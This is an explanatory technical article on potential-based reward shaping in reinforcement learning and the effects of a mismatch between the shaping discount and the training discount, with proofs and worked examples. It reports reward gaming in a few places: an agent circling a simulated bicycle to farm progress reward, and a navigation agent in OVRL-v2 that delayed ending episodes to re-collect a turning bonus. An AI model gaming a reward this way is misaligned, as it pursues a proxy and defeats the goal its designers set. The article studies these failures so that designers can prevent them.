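# Discount mismatch in potential-based reward shaping, and shaping under average reward

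## Reward shaping, potentials and the three ways of adding up reward

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. To speed up the learning, a designer assigns a number to every state the agent can be in, the potential Φ, and adds an extra reward that depends on how the potential changes from one state to the next. A move from state s to state s' earns an additional

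F(s, s') = βΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where β, the shaping discount, is a number between 0 and 1. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the best behaviour unchanged when β equals the discount that the agent applies to its own future rewards. Designers treat this form of shaping as safe because of that theorem. The guarantee is narrower than it looks, though, because it depends on how the agent adds up its rewards over time, and there are three common ways to do that.

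### A small decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, a courier robot starts at a depot and can serve either a near shop or a far shop. The near round trip takes two steps and gives a reward of 2, and the far one takes four steps and gives a reward of 5. The robot receives the reward when it returns to the depot. The states are the depot, the near shop and three points along the far trip. The robot has a choice only at the depot. Its moves always succeed, but in general an action only fixes a probability for each possible next state.

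A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The two policies worth comparing here are "always near" and "always far". The value V^π(s) is the expected return from following policy π from state s, and the Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. These definitions do not yet specify how the return is calculated.

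### Discounted return, undiscounted total and gain

The discounted return counts each reward for less the later it comes. If r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the return discount, lies between 0 and 1, the return is

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

and the sum is finite as long as γ < 1 and the rewards are bounded. For the courier, always near is worth 2γ/(1 − γ²) from the depot and always far is worth 5γ³/(1 − γ⁴). At γ = 0.9 these come to 9.47 and 10.60, so the far trip wins. At γ = 0.8 they come to 4.44 and 4.34, and the near trip wins. The switch happens at γ ≈ 0.82. Neither the town nor the pay has changed between the two cases, which means that the discount is part of the statement of the task.

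With γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of rewards. This suits tasks that end, because on an endless run both courier policies earn an infinite total and the totals can't rank them. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, lists the usual conditions. There is an absorbing state that the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing more, and every policy reaches that state with probability 1. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) allows slightly more. Either the process runs for a limited number of steps, or the agent can reach a zero-reward goal from anywhere and every other state yields a negative reward. In the second case, a policy that never reaches the goal accumulates an unlimited loss. If the courier's job ended at its first return to the depot, the two policies' totals would be 2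 and 5.

For work that never ends there is also the gain, a policy's long-run average reward per step:

ρ^π(s) = lim (1/T) · E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1}] as T → ∞.

Both *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) and *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) define the gain this way. The courier's gain is 1 for always near and 1.25 for always far. The formula includes the starting state s because some MDPs have regions that the agent cannot leave, and then the average depends on where it started. Even so, *Bellman Residual Bracketing* restates the standard result that a single deterministic policy attains the highest gain from every state.

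*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that discounting is often a poor fit for continuing tasks, since its solutions are sensitive to where the agent starts, and pushing γ towards 1 makes learning slow and possibly unstable. But average reward ignores any finite amount of reward, so a courier that idles for a thousand steps before its first delivery has the same average reward, or gain, as one that sets off at once. Bias, which *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes as the reward a policy gathers compared to its gain, does capture this difference.

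### Why designers add reward, and how it goes wrong

Under all three objectives, the agent has nothing to learn from until it receives some reward. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) gives a simple example in which an agent must travel from point A to point B, and the reward is 1 close to B and zero everywhere else. The optimal policy under that reward is the intended one, but an untrained agent earns zero as it wanders and can't tell which moves are useful. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the same difficulty in robot manipulation when success registers only after a full sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. The natural remedy is to add an extra reward F for progress along the way. The agent then trains on the task reward plus F, while the designer still judges the result by the task reward alone.

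The best-known failure of this remedy comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, which Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Half of each circle heads towards the goal and earns reward, and the other half goes unpunished, so circling was a good solution to the problem as the designers had written it.

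Klassen illustrates the failure with a small example. Four states stand in a row before a goal worth 100, and each step between neighbouring states has a reward of −1. Suppose every step forward also earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then total (−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1, so without discounting the agent does best to move back and forth forever. The fix is to take back, when the agent leaves a state, whatever bonus it received for entering. The four states get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also gets 9, and the change in potential is added to each step's reward. A step forward between the four states still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3, so the round trip totals −2, as it did before the bonus.

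### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Shaping is matched when β = γ, so that F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The sufficiency half of the theorem guarantees that, under the conditions given in the proof below, a policy is optimal with matched shaping if and only if it is optimal without shaping.

*Robusta* (2021) restates the necessity result as follows: if F does not have the potential-based form for any Φ, then there exist a transition function and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal in the original task. So no other added term is safe for all transition functions and rewards, though some are harmless in particular tasks. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 1 each time the courier sets out for the far shop. At γ = 0.9 the far trip was already better, so the bonus does not change the optimal route. In a town where the reward at the far shop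 is 4, always going to the near shop is worth 9.47 and always going to the far shop is worth only 8.48, but the bonus raises the value of the far trip to 11.39 and the courier learns the wrong route. A potential-based term would be safe in either town, so the designer would not need to know which one the courier is in.

The necessity half of the 1999 proof assumes that any transition might be possible. Designers usually know more than this. In a grid world with unknown walls, for instance, they know that the agent cannot jump across the map. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that shaping with a bounded potential is still the only safe addition under this kind of partial knowledge, provided that wherever the agent might pass from one state to either of two others, different actions could lead to each. Other safe bonuses exist if the designer restricts the problem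 further or monitors the learner during training. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that uses the agent's own value estimates to correct a bonus during training, so that inferior actions stay inferior.

### The telescoping proof

Sufficiency has a short proof. Take any run through states s_0, s_1, …, s_T. At step t the agent receives the shaping reward γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) and weights it by γ^t. The discounted shaping rewards therefore add up to

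[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^{T−1} Φ(s_{T−1})].

Every potential between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same weight, and cancels. What remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If γ < 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, and an endless run collects −Φ(s_0) in shaping reward whatever the agent does along the way. Averaging over the possible runs gives, for every policy π,

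V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s),

where V' is the value with shaping. The amount Φ(s) depends on the starting state and not on the policy, so all policies move down (or up) together and their order from that state stays as it was. This proves a little more than the theorem states. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies survive too: a policy that falls short of the best by some margin falls short by the same margin after shaping.

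The courier example illustrates this cancellation. Suppose the potential rises as the next payment approaches, from 1 at the depot to 2 at the near shop, and to 2, 3 and 4 at the three points of the far trip. With β = γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are 0.8 and −1.1 on the near trip, and 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and −3.1 on the far trip. If the courier repeats either trip forever, the discounted shaping rewards sum to exactly −1, the negative of the depot's potential. Shaping therefore lowers the near trip's value from 9.47 to 8.47 and the far trip's from 10.60 to 9.60, so the far trip is still better.

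A loop can earn shaping reward, though people often summarize the theorem by saying that it earns none. A return to the same state after n steps brings (γ^n − 1)Φ(s), which is positive when Φ(s) is negative. An agent that stands still in a state of potential −10, with γ = 0.9, collects +1 in shaping reward at every step. It gains no advantage, as Bahrpeyma explains, because the discounted sum of shaping rewards is the same for every policy. The total is 10 whether the agent stays or leaves at once. Negative potentials are common because minus the distance to a goal is the obvious choice for navigation. Ng and colleagues used one on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded with probability 0.8. They estimated about 0.8 squares of progress per step and set the potential to minus the distance divided by 0.8.

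That potential was chosen as a rough estimate of the optimal value function V*. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where Q* is the Q-value under optimal play. This is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent can find an optimal policy by looking one step ahead. By the theorem, the optimal policies stay the same whether the potential is good or bad, but MIT warns that a poor choice can still hinder training.

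Matched shaping can also be seen as harmless because it amounts to changing the learner's initial Q-values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with matched shaping makes the same updates, given the same experience, as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s), and that the two agents choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values.

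The proof used two assumptions, and either can fail. One is that the discount in the shaping term, β, equals the agent's discount, γ. The sum of discounted rewards adds βΦ(s_{t+1}) with weight γ^t, then subtracts Φ(s_{t+1}) with weight γ^{t+1} one step later. These terms cancel only if β = γ. If a designer uses 0.99 in the shaping term and trains the agent with 0.95, a remainder is left at every step.

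The other assumption is that γ^T Φ(s_T) vanishes. When a run stops after finitely many steps, or when γ = 1, this term can remain, and it can favour one policy over another because it depends on where the agent ended up. Grześ removes it by setting the potential of the final state to zero. The gain criterion has no final state to adjust and no discount to shrink the term, so the sum of shaping rewards, Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), need not converge.

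## The reward left over when the two discounts differ

A training program can set the shaping discount and the return discount to different values. In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) used videos of runners to shape the reward of a simulated humanoid, and they state that the two discounts must be equal. If they differ, the agent maximises something other than the task reward, and a line of algebra shows what it maximises instead.

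### Splitting the shaping term

Add and subtract γΦ(s') in the shaping term:

βΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (β − γ)Φ(s').

The bracketed term is matched shaping, which has no effect on which policies are optimal. The leftover reward, (β − γ)Φ(s'), is added at every step and depends only on the state the agent enters. With a shaping discount of 0.99 and a return discount of 0.95, it is 0.04 times that state's potential. Mismatched shaping therefore has the same optimal policies as an unshaped task with reward r + (β − γ)Φ(s'), so a fraction of Φ becomes part of the objective even though the designer meant it only to guide learning.

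To find the effect on values, take γ < 1 and a bounded potential, and let the agent follow a policy π from s through later states s_1, s_2, s_3 and so on. The matched part contributes −Φ(s), as before. The leftover part contributes its own discounted sum:

V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s) + (β − γ) · E[Φ(s_1) + γΦ(s_2) + γ²Φ(s_3) + …].

Only the last term depends on where the policy goes, so only that term can change the ranking.

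The last term is easier to read as an average. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying the sum by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of the potentials ahead, in which nearer states count for more. Write Φ̄^π(s) for this discounted average. Then

V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s) + [(β − γ)/(1 − γ)] · Φ̄^π(s).

In the earlier courier example, the potentials were 1 at the depot, 2 at the near shop, and 2, 3 and 4 along the far trip. At γ = 0.8, the discounted average potential from the depot is 1.56 for always near and 2.53 for always far. Without shaping, the near trip leads by 0.11. With β = 1, the multiplier (β − γ)/(1 − γ) equals 1, so shaping adds 0.98 more to the far trip than to the near trip, which puts the far trip ahead.

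If β is above γ, the multiplier is positive and the agent earns reward for spending time in high-potential states, but if β is below γ, the agent loses reward for being there. Since β is at most 1, the multiplier can't exceed 1, but it can be a large negative number when β is below γ. For example, a shaping discount of 0.95 with a return discount of 0.99 gives a multiplier of −4, while swapping them gives 0.8.

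Leaving out the discount matters even when it is as close to 1 as 0.99. With β = 1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the leftover reward per step from 0.1Φ(s') to 0.01Φ(s'), but the discounted weights then add up to 100 instead of 10, so the multiplier is still 1.

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values extends to this case. Substituting the split into the Q-learning update shows that a mismatched agent learns like an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) and whose reward is higher by (β − γ)Φ(s'). Experience gradually overwrites the initial values, but the agent receives the extra reward for as long as it trains.

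### A choice between two loops

In a small example, an agent starts in a state with potential 0, moves into one of two loops for no reward, and stays there forever. Loop a gives a reward of 1 per step and has potential 0, while loop b gives 0.9 per step and has potential K. With a return discount of 0.9, loop a is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 from the start state and loop b is worth 8.1, so a is the right choice.

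Shaping adds nothing to loop a, where every potential is 0. In loop b, it adds βK when the agent enters and βK − K at each later step. The discount weights of those later steps sum to 9.

| Shaping discount β | Shaping reward on entering b | Shaping reward per later step in b | Discounted total for b | Agent prefers b when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | 0 | K | K > 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.95K | −0.05K | 0.5K | K > 1.8 |
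| 0.9 (matched) | 0.9K | −0.1K | 0 | never |
| 0.8 | 0.8K | −0.2K | −K | K < −0.9 |

The totals agree with the value identity. The average potential ahead in b is K, and the multipliers are 1, 0.5, 0 and −1.

In the matched row, the discount inside the shaping term cancels the bonus for entering b. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) splits matched shaping into progress, Φ(s') − Φ(s), and a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s'). The agent receives K for progress when it enters b, and loses 0.1K at every step that ends in b, including the first. The discounted losses add up to 0.1K(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = K, the same as the bonus. Setting β = 1 removes these losses, so the agent keeps K.

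*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that when potentials are positive, matched shaping gives a negative reward for any improvement smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99, an agent in a state of potential 10 must raise the potential by more than about 0.10 in one step to receive a positive shaping reward. A designer who sees small improvements punished in the training logs may well take the shaping discount for a mistake and drop it, even though it kept the shaping neutral.

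Shaping without a discount has been used in robot navigation. Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, trained an agent to find the place in an unfamiliar building where a given photograph was taken. An earlier reward function rewarded the agent for turning towards the goal once it was within a set radius. Their agent exploited this by never ending the episode and instead repeatedly entering the radius, turning to face the goal, going out and turning back. They replaced the bonus with a difference of potentials, treating the angle to the goal as π everywhere outside the radius, so that an agent that leaves loses whatever it gained inside.

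Neither this term nor their reward for getting closer to the goal contains a discount, so β = 1. The rewards around the loop therefore sum to zero only if the agent does not discount them. A discounting agent that gains x and loses it n steps later has a net gain of x(1 − γⁿ). For a turn worth 2, with n = 10 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.19 per loop. In practice, agents that had exploited the earlier reward did not exploit the new one. The agent also received a small penalty for every step and earned its main reward only by stopping near the goal, and both discourage looping.

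A shaping discount that is too low can make an accurate potential lead the agent to the worse choice. Suppose the designer of the two loops knew the optimal values and used them as the potential: 9 at the start, 10 in loop a and 9 in loop b. With β = 0.8 the shaped values from the start are −10 for a and −9.9 for b, so the agent picks b, the worse loop. Loop a loses more value because its potential is higher, which correctly reflects its higher optimal value. With β = 1 the same potential increases a's lead from 0.9 without shaping to 1.9.

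### Adding a constant to the potential

The zero point of a potential is usually arbitrary. Minus the distance to the goal and 100 minus that distance describe the same preferences. Adding a constant c to every potential changes the shaping reward at each step by

βc − c = −(1 − β)c.

In an endless task, every policy collects this amount at every step, for a total of −(1 − β)c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same whether or not the discounts match. Only differences between potentials can change the ranking. For example, if the designer of the two loops raises all three potentials by 10 and uses β = 0.95, every reward falls by 0.5 and both loops lose 5 in value, but the agent still switches to b when b's potential exceeds a's by 1.8.

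Conversely, Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant reward b to every step is the same as matched shaping with a constant potential of b/(γ − 1). At γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step corresponds to a potential of −10 everywhere. They add that such a constant can change the optimal policy in tasks that end, because a run that stops sooner collects the constant fewer times. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, also warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed ending.

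When the two discounts match, setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ prescribes, solves the problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar work this out for the case of adding a constant c to every other potential. The shaping reward changes by −(1 − γ)c on each ordinary step and by −c on the last step. After discounting, these changes add up to −c, however long the run lasts.

With mismatched shaping, the discounted sum of shaping rewards depends on the length of the run. Suppose an agent is in a loop that gives a reward of −1 per step, with an exit that ends the task at no reward, and let γ = 0.9. Leaving at once is worth 0 and staying forever is worth −10. Suppose also that the loop has a potential of 20 and the final state has a potential of 0. Under matched shaping, staying is worth −30 and leaving −20, so leaving is still better by 10. With β = 1 in the shaping term, staying is worth −10,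 as it was without shaping, but leaving is still worth −20 because the agent loses the loop's potential. The agent therefore stays in the loop forever.

Shifting the potential by a constant can affect how fast the agent learns even when it doesn't change the optimal policy. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that, under matched shaping, raising the whole potential by c acts like raising all the initial Q-values by c. Müller and Kudenko tested different initial Q-values on a 25-by-25 grid, with the optimal values as the potential. Agents whose initial Q-values were all 1 or all −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Agents that started from 0 learned quickly but took a long time to settle, and starting from 0.01 fixed this. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend choosing the shift to suit the task reward and the initial Q-values, though they warn that the shift can distort the reward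 for entering a final state.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a shift to test an explanation for failed training. Their agent had to cross a small grid through a gap in a wall, and it could see only the 5-by-5 patch of cells around itself. The potential was minus the shortest-path distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. With this negative potential, the agent received a small reward at every step, even for turning on the spot or bumping into a wall. Three of ten runs never learned the task. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time had a higher undiscounted total reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

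That suggested the leftover per-step reward was the cause, but this reward alone cannot explain the loops, because they persisted after raising the potential by 1 made it negative. Two of ten runs still failed, while all ten runs without shaping learned. Ten runs are too few to compare the two failure rates closely.

### Wrong shaping discount or different training discount

The two discounts can differ because the designer put the wrong discount into the shaping term, or because the agent trains with a discount other than the task's. The leftover reward has the same formula in both cases, but the fix is different.

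Suppose first that the agent trains with the task discount and only the shaping term is wrong. The navigation reward has this fault whenever the task discount is below 1. Generated reward code can have it too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports that its language-model rewards do not enforce the discount correction, so it claims no guarantee for them. Some of those rewards also include penalties for stagnation, which no choice of discount would make potential-based. Where the discount is the only fault, setting β = γ removes the leftover reward, and the agent is back to solving the original task.

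A method can also use two different discounts without producing any leftover reward. In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents on simulated household chores and online shopping. They use one discount for returns and another, set to 1 by default, for differences of potential, but they never add those differences to the reward. Instead, they group actions taken from the same observed state, subtract the group's mean difference from each action's difference, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Every action in the group shares the same Φ(s), so the subtraction removes it. The discount multiplies all the remaining terms equally, so the division removes it too, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The choice of discount for the potentials therefore has almost no effect on this signal. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that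 their method preserves the optimal policy.

In the other case, the shaping term uses the task discount and the agent trains with a different one, usually lower. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this is common because a lower discount tends to make learning with deep neural networks more stable, even when the objective is undiscounted. The discount is then as much a setting of the learning algorithm as part of the task. Some designers create the mismatch on purpose. In *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024), the shaping term keeps the task discount while the training discount rises from 0 to match it.

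Setting β equal to the training discount removes the leftover reward here as well, but the agent can still learn the wrong policy for the task, because the training discount can change which policy is best even without shaping. Suppose the courier's task discount is 0.9, which makes the far trip the right one, and the agent trains with 0.8. It learns the near trip without shaping, and adding shaping with β = 0.8 doesn't change that, because matched shaping preserves the best policy under the training discount.

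With β = 0.9 the multiplier is 0.5, and the shaped values are 4.22 for always near and 4.60 for always far, so the mismatch leads the agent to learn the right trip. The courier's potential rises on the way to the larger payment, and the leftover reward therefore offsets the agent's short-sightedness. A potential highest at the near shop could have strengthened the wrong choice.

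## Which optimal policies survive a mismatch

A mismatch between the two discounts does not always change the best policy. In the two-loop example with β = 1, the agent still chose the right loop as long as the wrong loop's potential was below 0.9. If the designer knows nothing about the transitions, almost no potential is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Knowing the transitions adds a few more safe potentials, and knowing the task reward as well makes it possible to say how much worse the mismatch can make the agent's policy. Below, the agent trains with the task discount γ, and only the shaping discount β is wrong.

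### Unknown transitions

In an endless task, mismatched shaping is safe for all transitions and all task rewards only if the potential is constant. To prove this, take any potential that differs between two states, x and y, and build a task around them. The agent starts in x, where it can either stay or move to y, and once in y it stays there forever. The matched part of the shaping contributes −Φ(x) whatever the agent does. The leftover reward is (β − γ)Φ(x) for each step that ends in x and (β − γ)Φ(y) for each step that ends in y, so it favours one of the two states by

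D = |β − γ| · |Φ(x) − Φ(y)|

per step. Now let the task itself give a reward of D/2 for each step that ends in the other state. Without shaping, the agent should spend all its time in that other state. With shaping, it does better by D/2 per step in the state that the leftover favours, so no policy is optimal in both versions of the task. With β = 1, γ = 0.99 and potentials of 10 and 0, D is 0.1, and the shaping overturns a task reward of 0.05 per step.

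A constant potential, as shown earlier, does not affect the ranking of policies.

The necessity theorem leads to the same result. A mismatched term is safe for all transitions only if it equals matched shaping with some other potential Ψ, so that βΦ(s') − Φ(s) = γΨ(s') − Ψ(s) for every pair of states. Holding s' fixed shows that Φ and Ψ differ by a constant, and holding s fixed shows that βΦ and γΨ do too. So (β − γ)Φ is constant, and since β and γ differ, Φ must be constant.

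The theorem of Jenner and colleagues implies that if the designer can rule out some transitions, the equation has to hold only for those that remain. For example, suppose the potential depends only on the hour of the day, which is part of the state. No policy can change how the hour advances, so all policies collect the same leftover reward, and the mismatch doesn't change which policies are optimal, even though the potential varies from hour to hour. But such a potential does little to guide an agent, because it doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones.

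### Known transitions

When the designer knows the transition probabilities, the leftover reward needs to be harmless only under those probabilities. It is harmless for every task reward exactly when some bounded function ψ on the states satisfies

(β − γ) · E[Φ(s')] = ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s')]

for every state s and every action, where s' is the random next state after that action.

This condition is sufficient by the same telescoping argument. The right-hand side is matched shaping with potential −ψ, so its discounted sum from a starting state s_0 is ψ(s_0) for every policy, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The condition is also necessary. If the task reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so the leftover reward must give every policy the same total from each state. Let ψ(s) be this total. It must be the same whichever action the agent takes in s and however it continues, which is what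 the equation requires.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that, under known transitions, two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of matched shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward. Because reward can be moved between outcomes in this way, the equation above involves only the expected potential of the next state. The equation doesn't include multiplication by a constant, because no single leftover reward can be a multiple of every task reward.

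The equation is satisfied most simply when the agent's actions have no effect on future potentials, as with the clock or a potential based on the weather. It is not enough for the current action to have no effect on the next state's potential. Suppose an agent at a fork chooses between two corridors with potential 0, one leading to a room with potential 10 and the other to a room with potential 0. The next potential is 0 either way, and the agent has no choices to make inside a corridor. But the choice at the fork determines which room the agent enters, so the leftover reward affects that choice.

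The equation can also hold when the agent does control the potential. In the courier example at γ = 0.8, the potentials used so far give the two trips different discounted averages (1.56 and 2.53), so the leftover reward is worth more on one than on the other. If the designer raises the near shop's potential from 2 to about 3.76, both averages become 2.53. The leftover reward is then worth the same on either trip, and no choice of β can change the best route, whatever the task reward. The required potential depends on γ and on the length of the trips. It is about 3.89 at γ = 0.9, and a detour that added a step to the near trip would change it again.

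### Known task reward

Once the task reward is known too, the designer can compare how far the best policy is ahead with how much the leftover reward could shift the ranking. Let π* be an optimal policy without shaping and π a rival. By the value identity, π* leads in the shaped task by

V^π*(s) − V^π(s) + [(β − γ)/(1 − γ)] · [Φ̄^π*(s) − Φ̄^π(s)],

where Φ̄ is the discounted average of the potentials ahead. Both averages lie between the lowest and the highest potential, so they differ by at most the span of Φ. The leftover reward can therefore reduce the lead by at most

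|β − γ|/(1 − γ) × (span of Φ).

If π* beats every rival by more than this amount, it is still optimal with the mismatched shaping. The rivals are the deterministic policies that behave differently from π* when started in s. Randomized policies don't need to be checked because they can't beat the best deterministic policy, though one that nearly always copies π* could trail it by almost nothing.

The same quantity limits the damage when the best policy does change. Suppose the agent learns a policy π' that is optimal in the shaped task. Its shaped value is at least that of π*, so

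V^π*(s) − V^π'(s) ≤ [(β − γ)/(1 − γ)] · [Φ̄^π'(s) − Φ̄^π*(s)] ≤ |β − γ|/(1 − γ) × (span of Φ).

The left-hand side is the task value the agent gives up. If training stops at a policy within ε of the best shaped value, the loss can be larger by at most ε.

When β = 1, the factor |β − γ|/(1 − γ) equals 1 for every γ, so the loss is at most the span of the potential. For example, at γ = 0.99 a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 100, so if the potential has a span of 5 and the shaping term has no discount, the agent loses at most 5% of that value. The table gives the factor for other combinations of β and γ.

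| Shaping discount β | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

The loss in return is at most one span when the shaping discount β is above γ, but it can be many spans when β is below γ. A designer who doesn't know the exact training discount should therefore set β too high rather than too low.

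The two-loop example shows that the bound cannot be improved in general. Loop a leads by 0.9 and, for positive K, the span is K. With β = 1, the bound guarantees that the agent chooses loop a when K is below 0.9, and the agent does switch at K = 0.9. At K = 0.91 the agent loses 0.9, and the bound on the loss is 0.91.

For other tasks the bound can be far too conservative. The courier's far trip leads by 1.13 at γ = 0.9, and the potentials run from 1 to 4, a span of 3. The bound guarantees the far trip only for β between about 0.863 and 0.937, but the far trip stays best for every β from about 0.79 up to 1. One reason is that the bound allows for a policy that spends all its time at the highest potential and a rival that spends all its time at the lowest, whereas the courier's two averages (1.53 and 2.52) differ by only 0.99. The other is that the bound is the same for β above and below 0.9,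 even though the leftover reward above 0.9 favours the far trip, which was already better.

Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for a single task. A changed reward R' keeps the same optimal policies if and only if some function ψ satisfies

E[R'(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before the change. The function ψ is then the optimal value function under R', so checking the condition amounts to solving the shaped task. The span bound is cruder, but the designer can calculate it from the potential alone. The exact condition also covers ties. If two actions were equally good before shaping, even a tiny leftover reward can make one of them better, and the policies that use the other are then no longer optimal. The agent loses nothing in that case, since the surviving action is as good for the task as it ever was.

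### When the potential is unknown

Skalse and Abate reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about mismatched discounts in their work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. If the observed agent discounts by γ₁, matched shaping with γ₁ does not change its behaviour, whether it acts optimally or follows one of the standard models of an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the inferred reward contains a shaping term. If someone then trains a new agent on that reward with a different discount, γ₂, any shaping term in it is mismatched, with γ₁ in the role of β and γ₂ in the role of γ.

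Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain the problem with three states. From s_0 the agent can go straight to s_2, or it can go to s_1 first and then to s_2. Take any reward, raise it by γ₁X on the step from s_0 to s_1, and lower it by X on the step from s_1 to s_2. This is matched shaping with a potential of X at s_1 and 0 elsewhere. An agent that discounts by γ₁ multiplies the later loss by γ₁, so the two changes cancel. An agent that discounts by γ₂ multiplies it by γ₂ instead, and the detour through s_1 changes in value by

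γ₁X − γ₂X = (γ₁ − γ₂)X.

For example, let γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.95 and X = 100. The agent gains 90 on the first step and loses 100 on the second. Discounted at 0.9, the loss is 90, which cancels the gain and leaves the detour's value unchanged. Discounted at 0.95, the loss is 95, so the detour's value falls by 5, and a detour that was originally better by 2 is now worse by 3. The problem remains when the discounts are closer together. With γ₁ = 0.949 the detour loses only 0.1, but an X above 2,000 would again reverse the choice, and the observed behaviour places no limit on X.

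Skalse and Abate (2024) generalised this example into a theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For any reward, some of the rewards that produce the same behaviour under γ₁ are as far apart as two rewards can be under γ₂. This holds however close the discounts are, as long as they differ and the transitions are non-trivial. Transitions are trivial if, in every state, all actions lead to the same probabilities for the next state. The agent's choices then don't affect where it goes, so it never has to weigh a smaller reward now against a larger one later. A single state where two actions lead to different probabilities makes the transitions non-trivial, so the theorem covers practically every task of interest.

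The distance in the theorem runs from 0 to 1 and measures how differently two rewards rank policies. To calculate it, Skalse and Abate replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by matched shaping (with γ₂) and by moving reward between outcomes of the same action. They then scale both results to length 1 and take half the Euclidean distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two rewards put all policies in the same order and 1 if they put them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards, whose scaled versions are at right angles, are √2/2 or about 0.71 apart. The most an agent can lose by pursuing one reward instead of the other, as a share of the difference between the best and the worst policy, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance.

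The proof uses a potential of X at a single state and 0 everywhere else. It begins with the shaping term alone, without any task reward. Under γ₁ every policy has the same value. Under γ₂ the value of a policy π is

X(γ₁ − γ₂)n^π − pX,

where n^π is the expected discounted number of times that π enters the chosen state and p is the probability of starting there. Skalse and Abate show that, if the transitions are non-trivial, there is always a state whose n^π depends on the policy. One sign of X then ranks policies by how often they enter this state, and the opposite sign reverses the ranking. The two shaping terms are at distance 1 under γ₂, though under γ₁ no behaviour could tell them apart. When there is a task reward as well, adding a large enough multiple of either term drowns it out, and the distance between the two sums comes as close to 1 as desired.

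This is consistent with the span bound, because the theorem covers all potentials, however large, while the bound applies to one potential whose span the designer knows. When the span is limited, close discounts do limit the loss. With discounts of 0.949 and 0.95, the factor in the bound is 0.02, so a potential with a span of 50 can cause a loss of at most 1.

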